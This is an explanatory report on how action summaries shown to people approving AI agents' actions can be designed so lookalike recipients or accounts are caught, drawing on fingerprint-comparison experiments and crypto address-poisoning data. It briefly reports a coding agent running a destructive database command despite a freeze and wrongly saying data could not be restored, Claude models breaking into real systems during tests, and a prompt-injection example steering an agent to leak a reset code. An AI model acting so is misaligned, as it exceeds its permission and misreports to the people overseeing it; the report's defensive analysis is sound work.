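# Designing action summaries that human approvers of AI agents cannot be fooled by

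## What a person approving an AI agent's action sees

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, as well as by writing replies. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four core parts of most agents: the model, a system prompt that defines the agent's purpose, a memory of user data and earlier exchanges, and tools that let the agent act in the world. When asked to book a flight, the model works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and the traveller's name and date of birth. It takes these personal details from memory, searches for flights, enters the payment details and makes the booking.

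Makers of agents usually have them ask for permission before some actions. The approver is the person who allows or refuses the action. The action summary is what the approver sees about it, such as its kind, target, amount and some of its content. An approver who compares only some parts of an item makes a partial check, and an attacker who knows which parts people check can alter the others. Some ways of showing an action may still expose the change.

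Agents need approvers because their actions can depart from what the user wants. Wu and colleagues explain that an untrustworthy component may have influenced the model, the model may have made its own mistake, or the user may disagree with its plan. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent software, describes a case from July 2025. Despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive command against a live database and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. No person saw the exact command before it ran. The agent reported that the data could not be restored, but a restore later worked.

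### When an agent stops to ask

Products differ in which actions need approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files without asking, but Anthropic's documentation lists shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and file changes as needing approval. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands inside its working folder without asking, but asks before changing anything outside that folder or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

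For ordinary users, ChatGPT's app permission setting ranges from asking before every action, including reading, to allowing all supported actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a record, changing who can see a file or making a purchase may call for extra review. ChatGPT can also use its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT should then ask in the chat before a payment, a booking or anything else that would be hard to reverse.

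AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm for companies that build agents, warns that asking people to approve every action produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends letting agents read without approval, sending low-risk changes to one reviewer, and setting stricter rules for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Vendors are also automating some approvals. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and Codex can send eligible requests to a second agent. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would let an agent share a given piece of data, and it matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. These approaches reduce the number of prompts but don't make the remaining ones easier to judge.

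### What appears on the screen

Anthropic's documentation reproduces a Claude Code prompt. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is the program that runs the command) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The approver can say yes, say no, switch to the automatic mode, or say yes and stop Claude Code from asking again about commands that begin the same way. The prompt therefore presents the action both in plain English and as the exact command, and the approver may well read only the English.

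An approver can easily read a two-word command in full, but commands can be far longer. Claude Code always asks for approval of commands over 10,000 characters because its analysis can't parse them, so the commands that are hardest for a person to read in full always go to a person. The option to stop asking also covers later commands whose exact text the approver will never see. To limit this risk, Anthropic offers the option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow.

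ChatGPT's equivalent for connected apps is a card that describes the app and the proposed action, and OpenAI tells users to review the app, the account and the action before they allow it. Purchases have had their own screen since November 2026, when OpenAI launched a wallet for its personal agents, called dots. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the agent never has access to the actual card details and that every purchase requires a security check. These measures protect against a stolen card or a stranger holding the phone, but the safeguard against the agent buying the wrong thing or buying from the wrong seller is still a person reading a screen.

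Companies that build their own agents decide what the approval screen looks like. According to AWS, the agent in one of Amazon's systems pauses and sends the company's application the name of the function it would run and the values it would use. The application then shows the user a yes-or-no question, acting as the renderer, the program that turns an action's data into what the approver sees. It could present the same data as a table of raw values or as a friendly sentence.

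Advice differs on what a renderer should show. AWS wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences as well as the proposed action. In its slides, UT Austin recommends showing the exact targets, values, timing, identity of any content, and conditions that must hold. Their sample action publishes a make-up quiz for student 44301 in course 1451193. This is precise, but hardly any approver could tell from the screen whether 44301 is the right student. A name would be easier to recognise, but two students can share a name.

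### A payment to the wrong account

This report uses one invented example from here on. A small firm has an agent that manages its invoices, which is ordinary work for an agent. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices among the jobs for its cloud browser. The firm has bought from Alder Paper for years and pays it at account 6093 2714 8852. One morning the agent asks to pay Alder Paper $2,150. The name and amount are correct, but the account on the screen is 6093 2174 8852, with the 7 and the 1 swapped.

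A near-duplicate is a wrong item that somebody has chosen because it looks almost the same as the right one, such as an account number with two middle digits swapped. Suppose the approver presses "Allow" on a payment to that account and the money goes to a stranger. Any of three different failures could have caused the loss, and the bank statement would look the same for all of them.

Perhaps the summary accurately showed the wrong digits, but the approver missed them when comparing by eye. The approver might have read the name and the amount, glanced at the 6093 and the 8852, and checked no further.

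The summary may not describe the action that runs. If the screen shows the correct account, 6093 2714 8852, but the payment order contains a thief's account number, an approver could check all twelve digits and still send the money to the thief. The fault might be in the renderer, in the data it received, or in a change made after the approver answered, which is why some designs bind an approval to the exact data of the action.

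The approver may also have pressed "Allow" without looking, as on the previous forty mornings. High approval rates are a warning sign of this habit, though most of the requests may have deserved approval.

The remedies have little in common. Spacing the digits more clearly may help an approver who reads them, but it can't correct a false summary and does little for someone who has stopped reading. An experiment that counts only how many wrong actions people approved can't show which of these three problems led to the approvals, so the set-up of each study matters as much as its headline figure.

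### Who is behind the lookalike

The obvious explanation is that an outsider prepared the lookalike in advance. This is easy with web addresses, since anyone can register an available name one letter away from a supplier's. The practice is called typosquatting when the aim is to catch people who mistype or misread the real name. The Alder Paper case slightly overstates what an attacker can do, because banks assign account numbers and a thief can't simply choose one that resembles the supplier's.

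An attacker can also mislead the agent by planting text for it to read, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since retired, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. During its research, the agent finds a planted comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's email and send it to a malicious website. In the supplier's case, the planted text would only have to give a different account.

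The remaining source of error is the agent itself. A model that miscopies a number or picks the wrong one of two similar records shows the approver a lookalike even without an attacker. An agent can also do worse than make mistakes. Anthropic's September 2026 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no attempt at concealment, in Claude models that had broken into real systems during tests. One of them attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

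These threats differ in how much of the approver's screen they can affect. An outsider with a lookalike account controls one field. Planted text that has steered the model might also distort the plain-English description, if the same model writes it. AWS similarly tells builders not to rely on a language model to classify actions by risk if it has read the same untrusted content, since that content could lead the model to give a low rating.

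### What research on comparing codes can tell approvers

Much of the evidence on how well people catch near-duplicates comes from an older task, comparing security codes in encrypted messaging apps. Two users do this to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. Each phone displays a code computed from the encryption keys, and if the codes match, the keys match. Researchers have spent years measuring how often people get this comparison wrong.

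A fingerprint is a short code computed from a longer piece of data, so that people can compare the codes instead of the data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and in a well-made scheme even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. The reference is the trusted copy that a person compares an item against. It may be on another screen, on paper or in the person's memory.

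The size of a code is measured in bits, and n bits can distinguish 2 to the power n possibilities. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the twelve digits of Alder Paper's account number hold just under 40 bits, or a trillion possible numbers. An approver who reads only the first four and last four digits compares about 27 bits, or a hundred million possibilities. UT Austin's sample quiz also contains a fingerprint, a 256-bit code that appears in place of the questions. The slide shows only the code's first three characters, which carry 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4,096 codes.

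People who compare codes make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, they judge two different codes to be the same, and an attack gets through. In a false rejection, they judge two identical codes to be different. This causes a delay, such as Alder Paper getting its money a day late, but lets no attack through. A display should be scored on both errors, because an approver who refused every payment would make no false acceptances but would block every legitimate payment.

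Approving an action closely resembles the task in those experiments when the approver has something to compare with. Someone who checks the account number on the screen against the one on an old Alder Paper invoice is doing what the participants did. We can reasonably expect the same sorts of mistakes, though perhaps not at the same rates, since the experiments didn't test approvals themselves. Wu and colleagues studied agent permissions directly, asking 205 participants to judge invented scenarios, and found that people often granted too much or too little. But their study concerned which data people were willing to share and didn't test whether they could spot a wrong recipient.

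One difference is that names and account numbers are easier to imitate than fingerprints, which favours the attacker. Any change scrambles a fingerprint, so a wrong one normally looks nothing like the right one, and an attacker has to search through a great many candidates to find two that look alike. Changing a single character is enough to produce a similar name or account number, although a bank won't always issue it.

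The larger difference is that a participant in a comparison experiment usually has two codes and knows to compare them, while an approver often has only one item and a button. The Claude Code prompt shows the command that will run, with no correct command next to it. OpenAI advises people who use the cloud browser to check website addresses, which for most of them must mean checking against memory. The firm's approver could look up Alder Paper's account in the accounting software, but they would have to deliberately leave the prompt to do so, and if the agent is updating those records, the copy there may be wrong too. Otherwise, they have only their memory of the number, which may be just how it starts and ends.

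## Partial checking and attackers who know which parts get checked

An approver who remembers only how Alder Paper's account number starts and ends can check only those digits, so the account with the swapped digits passes. If people look at predictable parts of a code and an attacker can make those parts match, the check is only as strong as the parts people examine. Gmaxwell makes this argument about fingerprints in *visual fingerprint comparison*, a user page on the Bitcoin wiki. Comparing fingerprints in full is tedious, so people often compare a few digits at the beginning, the end or both, and an attacker with a lot of computing power can search for fingerprints that match there.

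Checking only part of a code can give far less protection than checking all of it. Many codes are hexadecimal, meaning they use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, and each character carries four bits. A 40-character code therefore holds 160 bits. Someone who reads only the first four and last four characters compares 32 bits, and an attacker who can produce codes at will needs about 4.3 billion tries on average to match those. Matching the same eight characters in a 400-character code would take just as many tries.

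The argument fails if either premise is false. It doesn't hold for bank account numbers, because a thief can't try billions of them. It would also fail if people checked characters in unpredictable positions, because an attacker wouldn't know which ones to match.

### Where people look

Meylan and colleagues in Lausanne tracked the eyes of 40 students as they verified downloads. Each student downloaded four programs, computed a checksum (a fingerprint of a file) for each, and compared its 64 hexadecimal characters with the checksum on the program's web page. On the third page, the researchers had changed the 44 middle characters and left the first ten and last ten alone. Fifteen students, or 38%, didn't notice. The researchers conclude that comparing checksums this way is cumbersome and error-prone.

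Students who looked over most of the checksum, or at several points along it, usually noticed when it was false. Those who missed the false checksum typically looked only at the beginning and the end. Because 44 of the 64 characters could differ from the real checksum, one careful look at the middle would normally have been enough to catch it.

The researchers divided the code on the screen into four parts and counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The average fell from 25 for the first part to 22, 14 and finally 11, which doesn't quite fit the usual picture of people checking both ends. So an attacker can be fairly confident that people will read the start of a code, but much less confident that they will read the end.

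How carefully someone checked seems to have been a personal habit. The students who later caught the false checksum had looked at the correct ones about three times as often as the other students, and for about four times as long (15.6 seconds against 4.0). Twelve of the 40 students already knew what checksums were, but they did no better. The researchers suggest that such people may be sloppier because they know that an accidental change would very probably alter the first few characters. An attacker, however, can leave those characters unchanged.

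The experiment took place in a laboratory, where participants had written instructions to compare two codes that were both on the screen. The researchers thought people would miss more in ordinary life, when they are eager to run the program. An approver trying to get a payment through is in a similar position, but the experiment did not test people approving an agent's actions.

More evidence comes from timing. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) reports an experiment from the University of York in which 162 people compared numeric codes like those in WhatsApp and Signal. Each person judged 20 pairs of codes, all of one length. Twelve pairs were identical, four were random, and four were hard pairs, meaning different codes that the experimenters picked because they look alike. The table gives the median time in seconds.

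| Pair | 20 digits | 40 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5.7 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Hard pair | 4.9 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Random | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Length made no real difference to the times for random pairs, which usually differ from the first digit on. The York researchers infer that people stop comparing as soon as they see a difference. The times for hard pairs fit this inference, since a person comparing from left to right would reach the wrong digits just after the midpoint.

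Stopping at the first difference isn't partial checking, because someone who reads every digit until one is wrong will catch any change. The people at risk are those who stop before finding a difference or reaching the end, and the spread of times suggests that quite a few participants did this. For identical codes, the quickest quarter of participants took about five seconds or less, whether the code had 20, 40 or 60 digits. The slowest quarter took at least 7.7 seconds for 20 digits and at least 14.8 for 60. It is hard to see how anyone could read 60 digits as quickly as 20, so some of the quick participants were presumably checking a fixed amount and ignoring the rest. At 60 digits, 39% of participants caught all four hard pairs and 31% caught none, which looks more like two kinds of reader than one slightly careless population.

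Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to more than the two ends of a code. In pilot studies for *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, by Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, participants said that changes at the beginning, at the end and at line breaks were easy to detect. A code on three lines has line breaks in its middle, so its layout might draw people's eyes there.

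But this was feedback from a pilot, and the York data give a reason to doubt it. The 40-digit codes there filled two lines of four groups each, and the wrong group was the fifth, at the start of the second line. Participants still accepted 31% of those pairs. Even if line breaks do help, an attacker can also see the layout and put the differences somewhere else.

### How strong an attacker the experiments assume

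An experimenter who tests people on near-duplicates has to decide how similar to make them, which means guessing how much computing power an attacker has. Dechand and colleagues warn that assuming an unrealistically strong or weak attacker could skew the results.

The study used 112-bit codes and let the attacker match 80 of the bits. These included the first 24 and the last 24, because people often check the ends first. The other 32 bits, all somewhere in the middle, were wrong. In hexadecimal, this gives a 28-character code with eight wrong characters and the first six and last six correct.

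To match 80 of 112 bits, an attacker has to match the 48 outer bits but needs only average luck with the 64 in between, because any two random codes agree on about half their bits. Dechand and colleagues calculate that 2 to the power 49 tries would succeed about 66% of the time. The pairs participants saw were closer than that, because the researchers grouped the wrong bits into whole characters so that fewer characters changed. By a rough count, finding a hexadecimal code that close would take around 2 to the power 67 tries, or about 260,000 times as many.

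Software can also slow down each try by computing fingerprints with a function designed to require a lot of computation. The researchers assume it does this, and they cite an estimated cost of $610,000 for 2^38 tries and $16 billion for 2^53. Both sums far exceed what an attacker would gain by diverting a $2,150 payment. The attack becomes affordable when the function is fast or when people check only a few characters.

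The York experimenters instead assumed an attacker who matches all but one of the five-digit groups in the part of the code they can replace, however long the code is. Each user has one half of the code, and the attacker can replace only one half, so they must match 5 digits of a 20-digit code, 15 of a 40-digit code and 25 of a 60-digit code. Going from 40 digits to 60 takes ten billion times as much work, which the experimenters assume the attacker can do.

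This matters for the paper's main finding, that people miss more hard pairs as codes get longer. Part of the rise surely comes from the tedium of reading 60 digits. But the imagined attacker also gets far stronger with code length, whereas a real one with a fixed budget would have to leave more of a long code wrong. The York researchers chose this design because short codes are used only where attackers have little time or access, and an attacker who could manage the 60-digit attack could match a 20-digit code completely, leaving participants nothing to spot.

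Different assumptions may also explain why results disagree. In the experiment by Dechand and colleagues, people missed about 6% of attacks on 34-digit codes, while in the York experiment they missed 31% on 40-digit codes. The York researchers suggest that the earlier participants were unusually attentive. Those participants may instead have had more errors to find, since their codes had 32 wrong bits, or roughly ten digits, while the York codes had at most five wrong digits, all in one group. *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) also tested people with codes that were similar to the right one but did not fully match it, and participants missed 35% of attacks on 48-digit codes. Applying any of these percentages to an approval screen requires knowing how many characters were wrong and where.

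### Addresses with the middle left out

The best evidence on partial checks outside the laboratory comes from cryptocurrency, where attackers produce lookalike addresses in bulk and the losses are public. Ethereum is a shared public ledger on which people hold and send digital money. They use a program called a wallet to pay each other at addresses of 40 hexadecimal characters. Nobody can reverse a payment once the ledger has recorded it.

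To save room, wallets often show only the two ends of a 40-character address. *EthClipper* (2021) points out that MetaMask, one of the most popular Ethereum wallets, replaced 80% of the characters with an ellipsis. That leaves eight characters, or 32 bits out of 160. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) says that users often identify an address by its beginning and end alone.

A shortened display is a worse problem than a careless reader, because even a careful reader can't catch a change in the part that is hidden. The students in Lausanne saw the full code, and 62% of them caught the change. A summary that showed Alder Paper's account as "6093…8852" would look the same for the right account and for a wrong one with the same first and last four digits.

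Attackers exploit this through address poisoning. After someone makes a payment, the attacker gets an address that looks like the recipient's into that person's transaction history, for instance by sending them a tiny amount of money from the lookalike address. The next time the victim wants to pay the same recipient, they may copy the lookalike from their history by mistake.

Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, searched two ledgers, Ethereum and the cheaper Binance Smart Chain, for such cases between July 2022 and June 2024. They started with ordinary payments in a few stablecoins (tokens pegged to the dollar). For each payment, they looked for a second address that had dealings with the sender within about the next 20 minutes and matched at least the first three and last four characters of the recipient's address. They counted an attack as successful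 only if the victim paid the lookalike address after it had appeared in the victim's transaction history.

That last condition excludes accidental typing mistakes, which the researchers counted separately, finding 681 with losses of $5.5 million. They also tested their detector on another team's list of known addresses, where it found 97.2% of the lookalikes and raised no false alarms. The table below shows the main results. Its last two rows are calculated from the others.

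| | Ethereum | Binance Smart Chain | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million | 270.1 million |
| Targeted addresses | 1.3 million | 16.1 million | 17.4 million |
| Payments to a lookalike | 1,738 | 4,895 | 6,633 |
| Money lost | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $83.8 million |
| Attempts per success | 10,000 | 52,000 | 41,000 |
| Loss per attempt | $4.57 | 1.8 cents | 31 cents |

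Only about 0.0025% of attempts succeeded, but the attacks were still profitable because each attempt cost so little. An attempt on Ethereum cost about a dollar and brought in $4.57 on average, while one on Binance Smart Chain cost about a cent and brought in 1.8 cents. A few huge thefts, including one of $20 million, greatly raise the Ethereum average, but it would still be about $1.50 without the 30 largest. The eight largest groups of attackers on Ethereum took in about $70.7 million and spent $15.3 million on fees and bait, not counting computing costs.

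The median loss on Ethereum was $2,160, almost exactly what the firm owes Alder Paper. Large sums didn't make everyone careful. One victim sent an attacker $1.999 million and then another $2 million within about two minutes.

The 0.0025% success rate counts attempts, most of which probably had no proper chance of fooling anyone, so it isn't the share of people whom a lookalike fools. The target may not have paid that recipient again, or may have taken the address from somewhere else. Many of the addresses that attackers imitated most were big exchanges' internal wallets, which ordinary users have no reason to pay, and Tsuchiya and colleagues found no successful attack involving them. The rate is higher when counted by target, with about one in 890 targeted Ethereum addresses losing money at least once. But the ledger doesn't record the times when someone looked at both addresses and chose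 correctly, so it can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

The victims also chose the recipient themselves, from a list that somebody had tampered with, rather than approving an agent's proposal. An approver sees a recipient the agent has already chosen and may have even less reason to look closely, though that is a guess.

### What made the attacks succeed

The attackers more often targeted people with larger balances, more transfers and bigger payments. Across all the lookalike addresses, how closely an address matched the real one was not strongly related to success. The partial-check argument predicts this for wallets that show only a few characters at each end, because users can't be influenced by a match in the part they don't see.

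However, in 79% of the successful attacks on Ethereum, the same victim was targeted with several lookalike addresses. The one that succeeded was disproportionately often the most similar or the first to appear. This comparison is better because it holds the victim and their wallet roughly constant, and it suggests that extra similarity helps at least sometimes. Some victims may have been using a display that showed more characters. Most wallets used to show three to five at each end, while the websites where people look up transactions showed six or seven. One group of attackers made an unusual number of lookalikes that matched at least seven characters at the start and six at the end. Tsuchiya and colleagues conjecture that this group was targeting different services from the rest, which would mean it had adjusted its lookalikes to what people could see.

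*Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* (Guan and Li, 2024) covers only Ethereum, from November 2022 to February 2024. It reports more than 1,800 victim addresses, with about $90 million in confirmed losses and up to $144 million in potential losses. The confirmed total is higher than Tsuchiya and colleagues' total, even though it covers a shorter period. But Tsuchiya and colleagues counted only a few stablecoins and call their figure a conservative lower bound. It leaves out, for example, one well-known theft of about $68 million in another token.

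The two teams disagree more about who is responsible. Guan and Li attribute 98% of the lookalike addresses to four entities, while Tsuchiya and colleagues, writing later, find 49 groups. Tsuchiya's team argues that automated programs sometimes copy attackers' transactions, which can make separate groups look like one. On either count, a small number of well-organised attackers were responsible for most of the attacks.

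More recent figures suggest that attempts have multiplied. An upgrade in December 2025 lowered Ethereum's fees, and Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the 90 days before and after it. Transfers of less than a cent in the stablecoin USDT rose from 4.2 million to 29.9 million, and in USDC from 2.6 million to 14.9 million. Transfers above a cent stayed fairly stable. Etherscan, which runs a site for looking up Ethereum transactions, cautions that some tiny transfers are legitimate but thinks a large portion are probably poisoning. One of its users got more than 89 email alerts shortly after making two payments.

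### Wallet displays and warnings

A summary that hides the middle of an address can't expose a change there, but showing the whole address may not be enough. The students in Lausanne had all 64 characters in front of them. A small study by Almutairi and Al-Megren, which *EthClipper* cites, suggests the same problem affects payments. They altered characters in Bitcoin addresses on a hardware wallet, a separate device on which the owner confirms each payment. The more characters still matched, the more often people approved the wrong address. This task is closer than any other in the evidence here to approving an agent's action, because the person must allow or refuse a proposed payment shown on a screen.

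Wallets can also warn people about bad addresses. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested browser-extension wallets on 1,000 known phishing addresses from January 2024 to March 2025. Twenty-nine gave no warning when a user was about to send money to one. Ten others could recognise addresses labelled as risky, but only three flagged all 1,000. The remaining seven flagged 8.56% on average, and none from the most recent two months.

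Such warnings depend on someone having already reported the address, so they are poorly suited to address poisoning, in which attackers used about 50 million different lookalike addresses in two years. The *WalletProbe* test used addresses from phishing in general, so even the three extensions with perfect scores might do much worse against a lookalike made for one particular victim.

Etherscan hides zero-value transfers by default and shows a reminder when someone copies an address from a suspicious transaction. It also highlights matching addresses together, so two that look nearly identical but aren't highlighted together are probably different. This lets a user notice a difference in the hidden middle of an address without reading it. Etherscan gives no figures on how many mistaken payments this prevents.

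## Comparing codes shown as digits, letters, words or sentences

Etherscan's highlighting saves people from reading addresses, but many checks still depend on someone reading and comparing two codes. A designer can write the same code in many ways, and a mismatch may be easier to see in some than in others. Dechand and colleagues tested six formats and show the same 112-bit value in each.

| Format | Example | Bits per symbol |
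|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 18e2 55fd b51b c808 601b ee5c 2d69 | 4 |
| Base32 | ddrf l7nv dpea qya3 5zoc 22i | 5 |
| Digits | 2016 507 6420 1070 394 1136 2973 991 70 | 3.3 |
| Words, PGP list | locale voyager waffle disable Belfast performance slingshot Ohio spearhead coherence hamlet liberty reform hamburger | 8 |
| Words, Peerio list | bates talking duke rummy slurps iced farce pound day | over 12 |
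| Sentences | Your line works for this kind power cruelly. (A second sentence of the same length follows.) | 7 on average |

Each three-digit group in the row of digits seems to have lost a leading zero. With the zeros put back, the code has 34 digits.

A format with a larger set of symbols needs fewer of them to represent the same value. Base32, which uses 32 different letters and digits, takes 23 characters, while hexadecimal takes 28. The PGP list has 256 words for each position, so 14 words are enough. Peerio, a messaging app, uses a much longer list taken from film subtitles, so it needs only nine. The sentences are generated by a program and are grammatical but, as the example shows, make little sense.

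Tools for encrypted email usually show codes in hexadecimal, WhatsApp and Signal show digits, and the password manager Bitwarden turns a user's key into five words. None of the experiments on these formats had people approve an agent's actions. Every rate in this section comes from people comparing codes, so applying it to approvals is an extrapolation.

### Six formats for one value

Dechand and colleagues recruited 1,047 people in 2015 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Each screen showed a code on a business card next to a code on a phone, and participants pressed a button to say whether the two matched. Everyone compared ten pairs in each of four formats. One pair in each ten was an attack, in which the codes matched at both ends but differed in part of the middle. Two further pairs were obviously different, and the researchers excluded the 46 people who got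 those wrong.

| Format | Attacks missed | Identical codes rejected | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.2 s |
| Words, PGP list | 8.8% | 0.5% | 13.0 s |
| Base32 | 8.5% | 2.6% | 10.2 s |
| Digits | 6.3% | 0.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words, Peerio list | 5.8% | 0.4% | 8.7 s |
| Sentences | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.3 s |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers compared every pair of formats and corrected for the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two formats were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Sentences clearly beat every other format except the Peerio words, where the p-value was 0.075. Digits and Peerio words each beat hexadecimal with a p-value of 0.048, just under the threshold. None of the other differences in missed attacks was significant. The experiment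 is therefore good evidence for preferring sentences to hexadecimal and weak evidence for preferring digits to hexadecimal, but it doesn't reliably rank digits, Base32 and the two word lists.

A second experiment by the same team shows how much these rates can vary for reasons unrelated to the format. Another 400 people compared only hexadecimal codes. They missed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 10.4% in the main experiment, where the codes were also in groups of four characters and the attacks were equally strong. The researchers suspect that people improved with practice on a single format, and that some less motivated participants had quit. The 3.6-point gap is wider than many of the gaps between formats in the table.

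People wrongly rejected matching sentences more often than matching digits, mostly when a long sentence ran onto another line of the phone's screen. Shorter sentences might fix this.

Participants' opinions of the formats only partly matched their performance. They liked sentences best and were most confident of comparing them without mistakes, and this confidence was justified. But they thought complicated-looking codes such as hexadecimal and Base32 were more secure, although all six formats carried the same number of bits and participants missed the most attacks with hexadecimal.

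At about ten seconds each, forty comparisons in a morning would take an approver nearly seven minutes, which is bearable, but the approver may be tempted to skip them. Nobody in the experiment caught an attack in under four seconds. The codes on an approval screen may be shorter than those in the experiment, but someone who presses "Allow" after two seconds is very unlikely to have compared a long one.

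### Why words did badly in another experiment

An older experiment seems to point the other way. *A Study of User-Friendly Hash Comparison Schemes* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2009) tested nine formats on 436 people, and English words did much worse than Base32.

Their codes were much shorter, at roughly 20 to 27 bits each. A Base32 code had five characters, and a word code had three words from a list of 512. Each person judged three pairs in every format. On average, half of the pairs were identical, a quarter were obviously different and a quarter were hard pairs. The website tilted one code in each pair by up to 30 degrees to imitate codes on two devices that don't line up.

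When the two codes were identical or obviously different, people got at least 94% right in every format. When the codes were different but looked alike, people got 86% right in Base32 but only 63% in English words. The best result on these harder pairs was 94%, for an abstract picture called Random Art, and the worst was 50%, for a flag of four coloured stripes.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In the later one, neither word list differed significantly from Base32, and only sentences beat it. But Hsiao's result for words is much worse than any result in the later experiment, probably mainly because the two teams made their wrong codes differently.

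To make a wrong word code, Hsiao and colleagues replaced one of the three words with a similar word. For example, "house-moons-food" became "house-moans-food", which changes one letter out of 14. To make a wrong Base32 code, they swapped two adjacent characters, as in VILXX and VLIXX, or exchanged one for a lookalike, such as S for 5, which changes one or two characters out of five. The wrong Base32 codes therefore differed from the correct ones in a much larger share of their characters than the wrong word codes did.

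Dechand's participants, on the other hand, knew that they didn't have to look for misspellings. People in a trial run had been unsure whether to check the spelling or only look for different words, so the researchers added a speech bubble to clarify this. An attack on a PGP code replaced about four of its 14 words. The replacements probably also looked unlike the original words, because the researchers chose them by flipping every bit of each original word's number on the list. If the list is alphabetical, this exchanges a word near the start for one near the end, and the two will seldom look alike.

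Dechand and colleagues measured whether people notice when an unrelated word replaces the right one, while Hsiao and colleagues measured whether they notice a changed letter. Someone who recognises familiar words at a glance should find the first task easy and the second hard.

The advantage of words therefore depends on how similar the permitted words are to each other. If a list contains "moons" but not "moans", changing one to the other gives an invalid code. If it contains both, a reader has to check the spelling, and words lose much of their advantage over letters. A designer can leave similar words off the list, but when every number is a valid code, two valid codes can differ in a single digit.

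Longer lists make the problem worse because, as Hsiao and colleagues warn, a large dictionary often has to contain similar words, such as "clam" and "calm". But a large dictionary also made the Peerio codes so quick to compare, because it allows a code to use fewer words. Bitwarden's five words carry at least 64 bits, while a phrase drawn from a 512-word list would need eight words to carry as many.

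Even within Hsiao's experiment, the choice of words strongly affected accuracy. Among people who knew English but none of the three Asian languages in the study, the share who judged a hard pair of word codes correctly ranged from 40.5% to 92.6%, depending on the pair. When the codes differed in "gaol" and "goal", 84% of this group saw the difference, compared with 64% of those who knew an Asian language. The researchers think "gaol" stood out because few Americans know this British spelling of "jail".

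Knowing the script helped more with Asian characters. Readers of Chinese got 76% of the hard pairs in Chinese characters right, while other participants got 53%. For Korean, the figures were 84% and 50%. Dechand and colleagues also warn that words and sentences may be harder for people who aren't native speakers. Approvers with different native languages might therefore need different formats for the same code.

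### Which experiment is closer to an approval

Hsiao's hard pairs are unrealistically close for fingerprints, because an attacker can't choose a fingerprint's words and has to keep trying keys until a suitable code appears. A code of three words from a list of 512 has about 134 million possible values. If each word has one close neighbour, three of those values are near-duplicates that differ from the real code by one such swap, and finding one takes about 45 million tries. An attacker who can make that many tries can very probably make 134 million and find an exact match. At a million tries a second, which Hsiao and colleagues thought realistic for devices in 2009, finding a near-duplicate takes under a minute and finding an exact match takes about two minutes.

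Names differ from codes because an attacker can write a similar name without having to search for one, and nobody chose suppliers' names to be clearly different from each other. An approver checking the name "Alder Paper" is therefore in much the same position as Hsiao's participants, who accepted 37% of hard word pairs. That figure is a better warning than the 3% of sentence attacks that Dechand's participants missed, but it is only a warning, because Hsiao's participants saw both versions side by side and weren't approving anything.

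Account numbers are somewhere in between. A thief can't choose one freely, but a miscopied number may differ from the right one only in two swapped digits. Hsiao's Base32 test used codes of only five characters, and people missed about one in seven of the hard pairs. Swapped characters were one of the two kinds of hard pair. The swapped digits in Alder Paper's account number are in the middle of twelve, so an approver could well miss them more often.

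The picture results should be read with similar care. Hsiao and colleagues generated 2,000 Random Art images and tested the five pairs that a program rated most alike. They built the word pairs by hand, some differing by only one letter. This difference in method may explain much of Random Art's 94% score, which also does not measure how many such pictures people can tell apart.

### A check in the middle of other work

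Participants in both of these experiments only had to compare codes. An approver usually has other work to finish, as did participants in an experiment by Tan and colleagues. Cranor, one of the researchers, describes it in her talk *Real humans, simulated attacks*. Participants played an accountant updating employees' Social Security numbers in a database. Each of the 30 updates required a security check in which they compared fingerprints, and one of the checks was an attack.

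One study tested five text formats and three kinds of picture on 661 people, each of whom used only one format. Attacks succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% in the worst. People missed the most attacks when the codes were shown as drawings of unicorns. Pictures were quicker to compare than text, but some kinds worked much better than others. People also made more mistakes when they had to pick the right code from several than when they checked whether two codes matched.

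In Tan's experiment, the text formats, which included digits, English words and pronounceable made-up words, all had similar rates of missed attacks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dechand's result for sentences, because Tan's experiment was much less able to detect such a difference. It had 661 attacks, one per person, or about 83 for each format, while Dechand's had 3,724. At the rates Dechand found, 83 attacks would produce eight or nine misses with hexadecimal and two or three with sentences, a difference that chance could easily hide.

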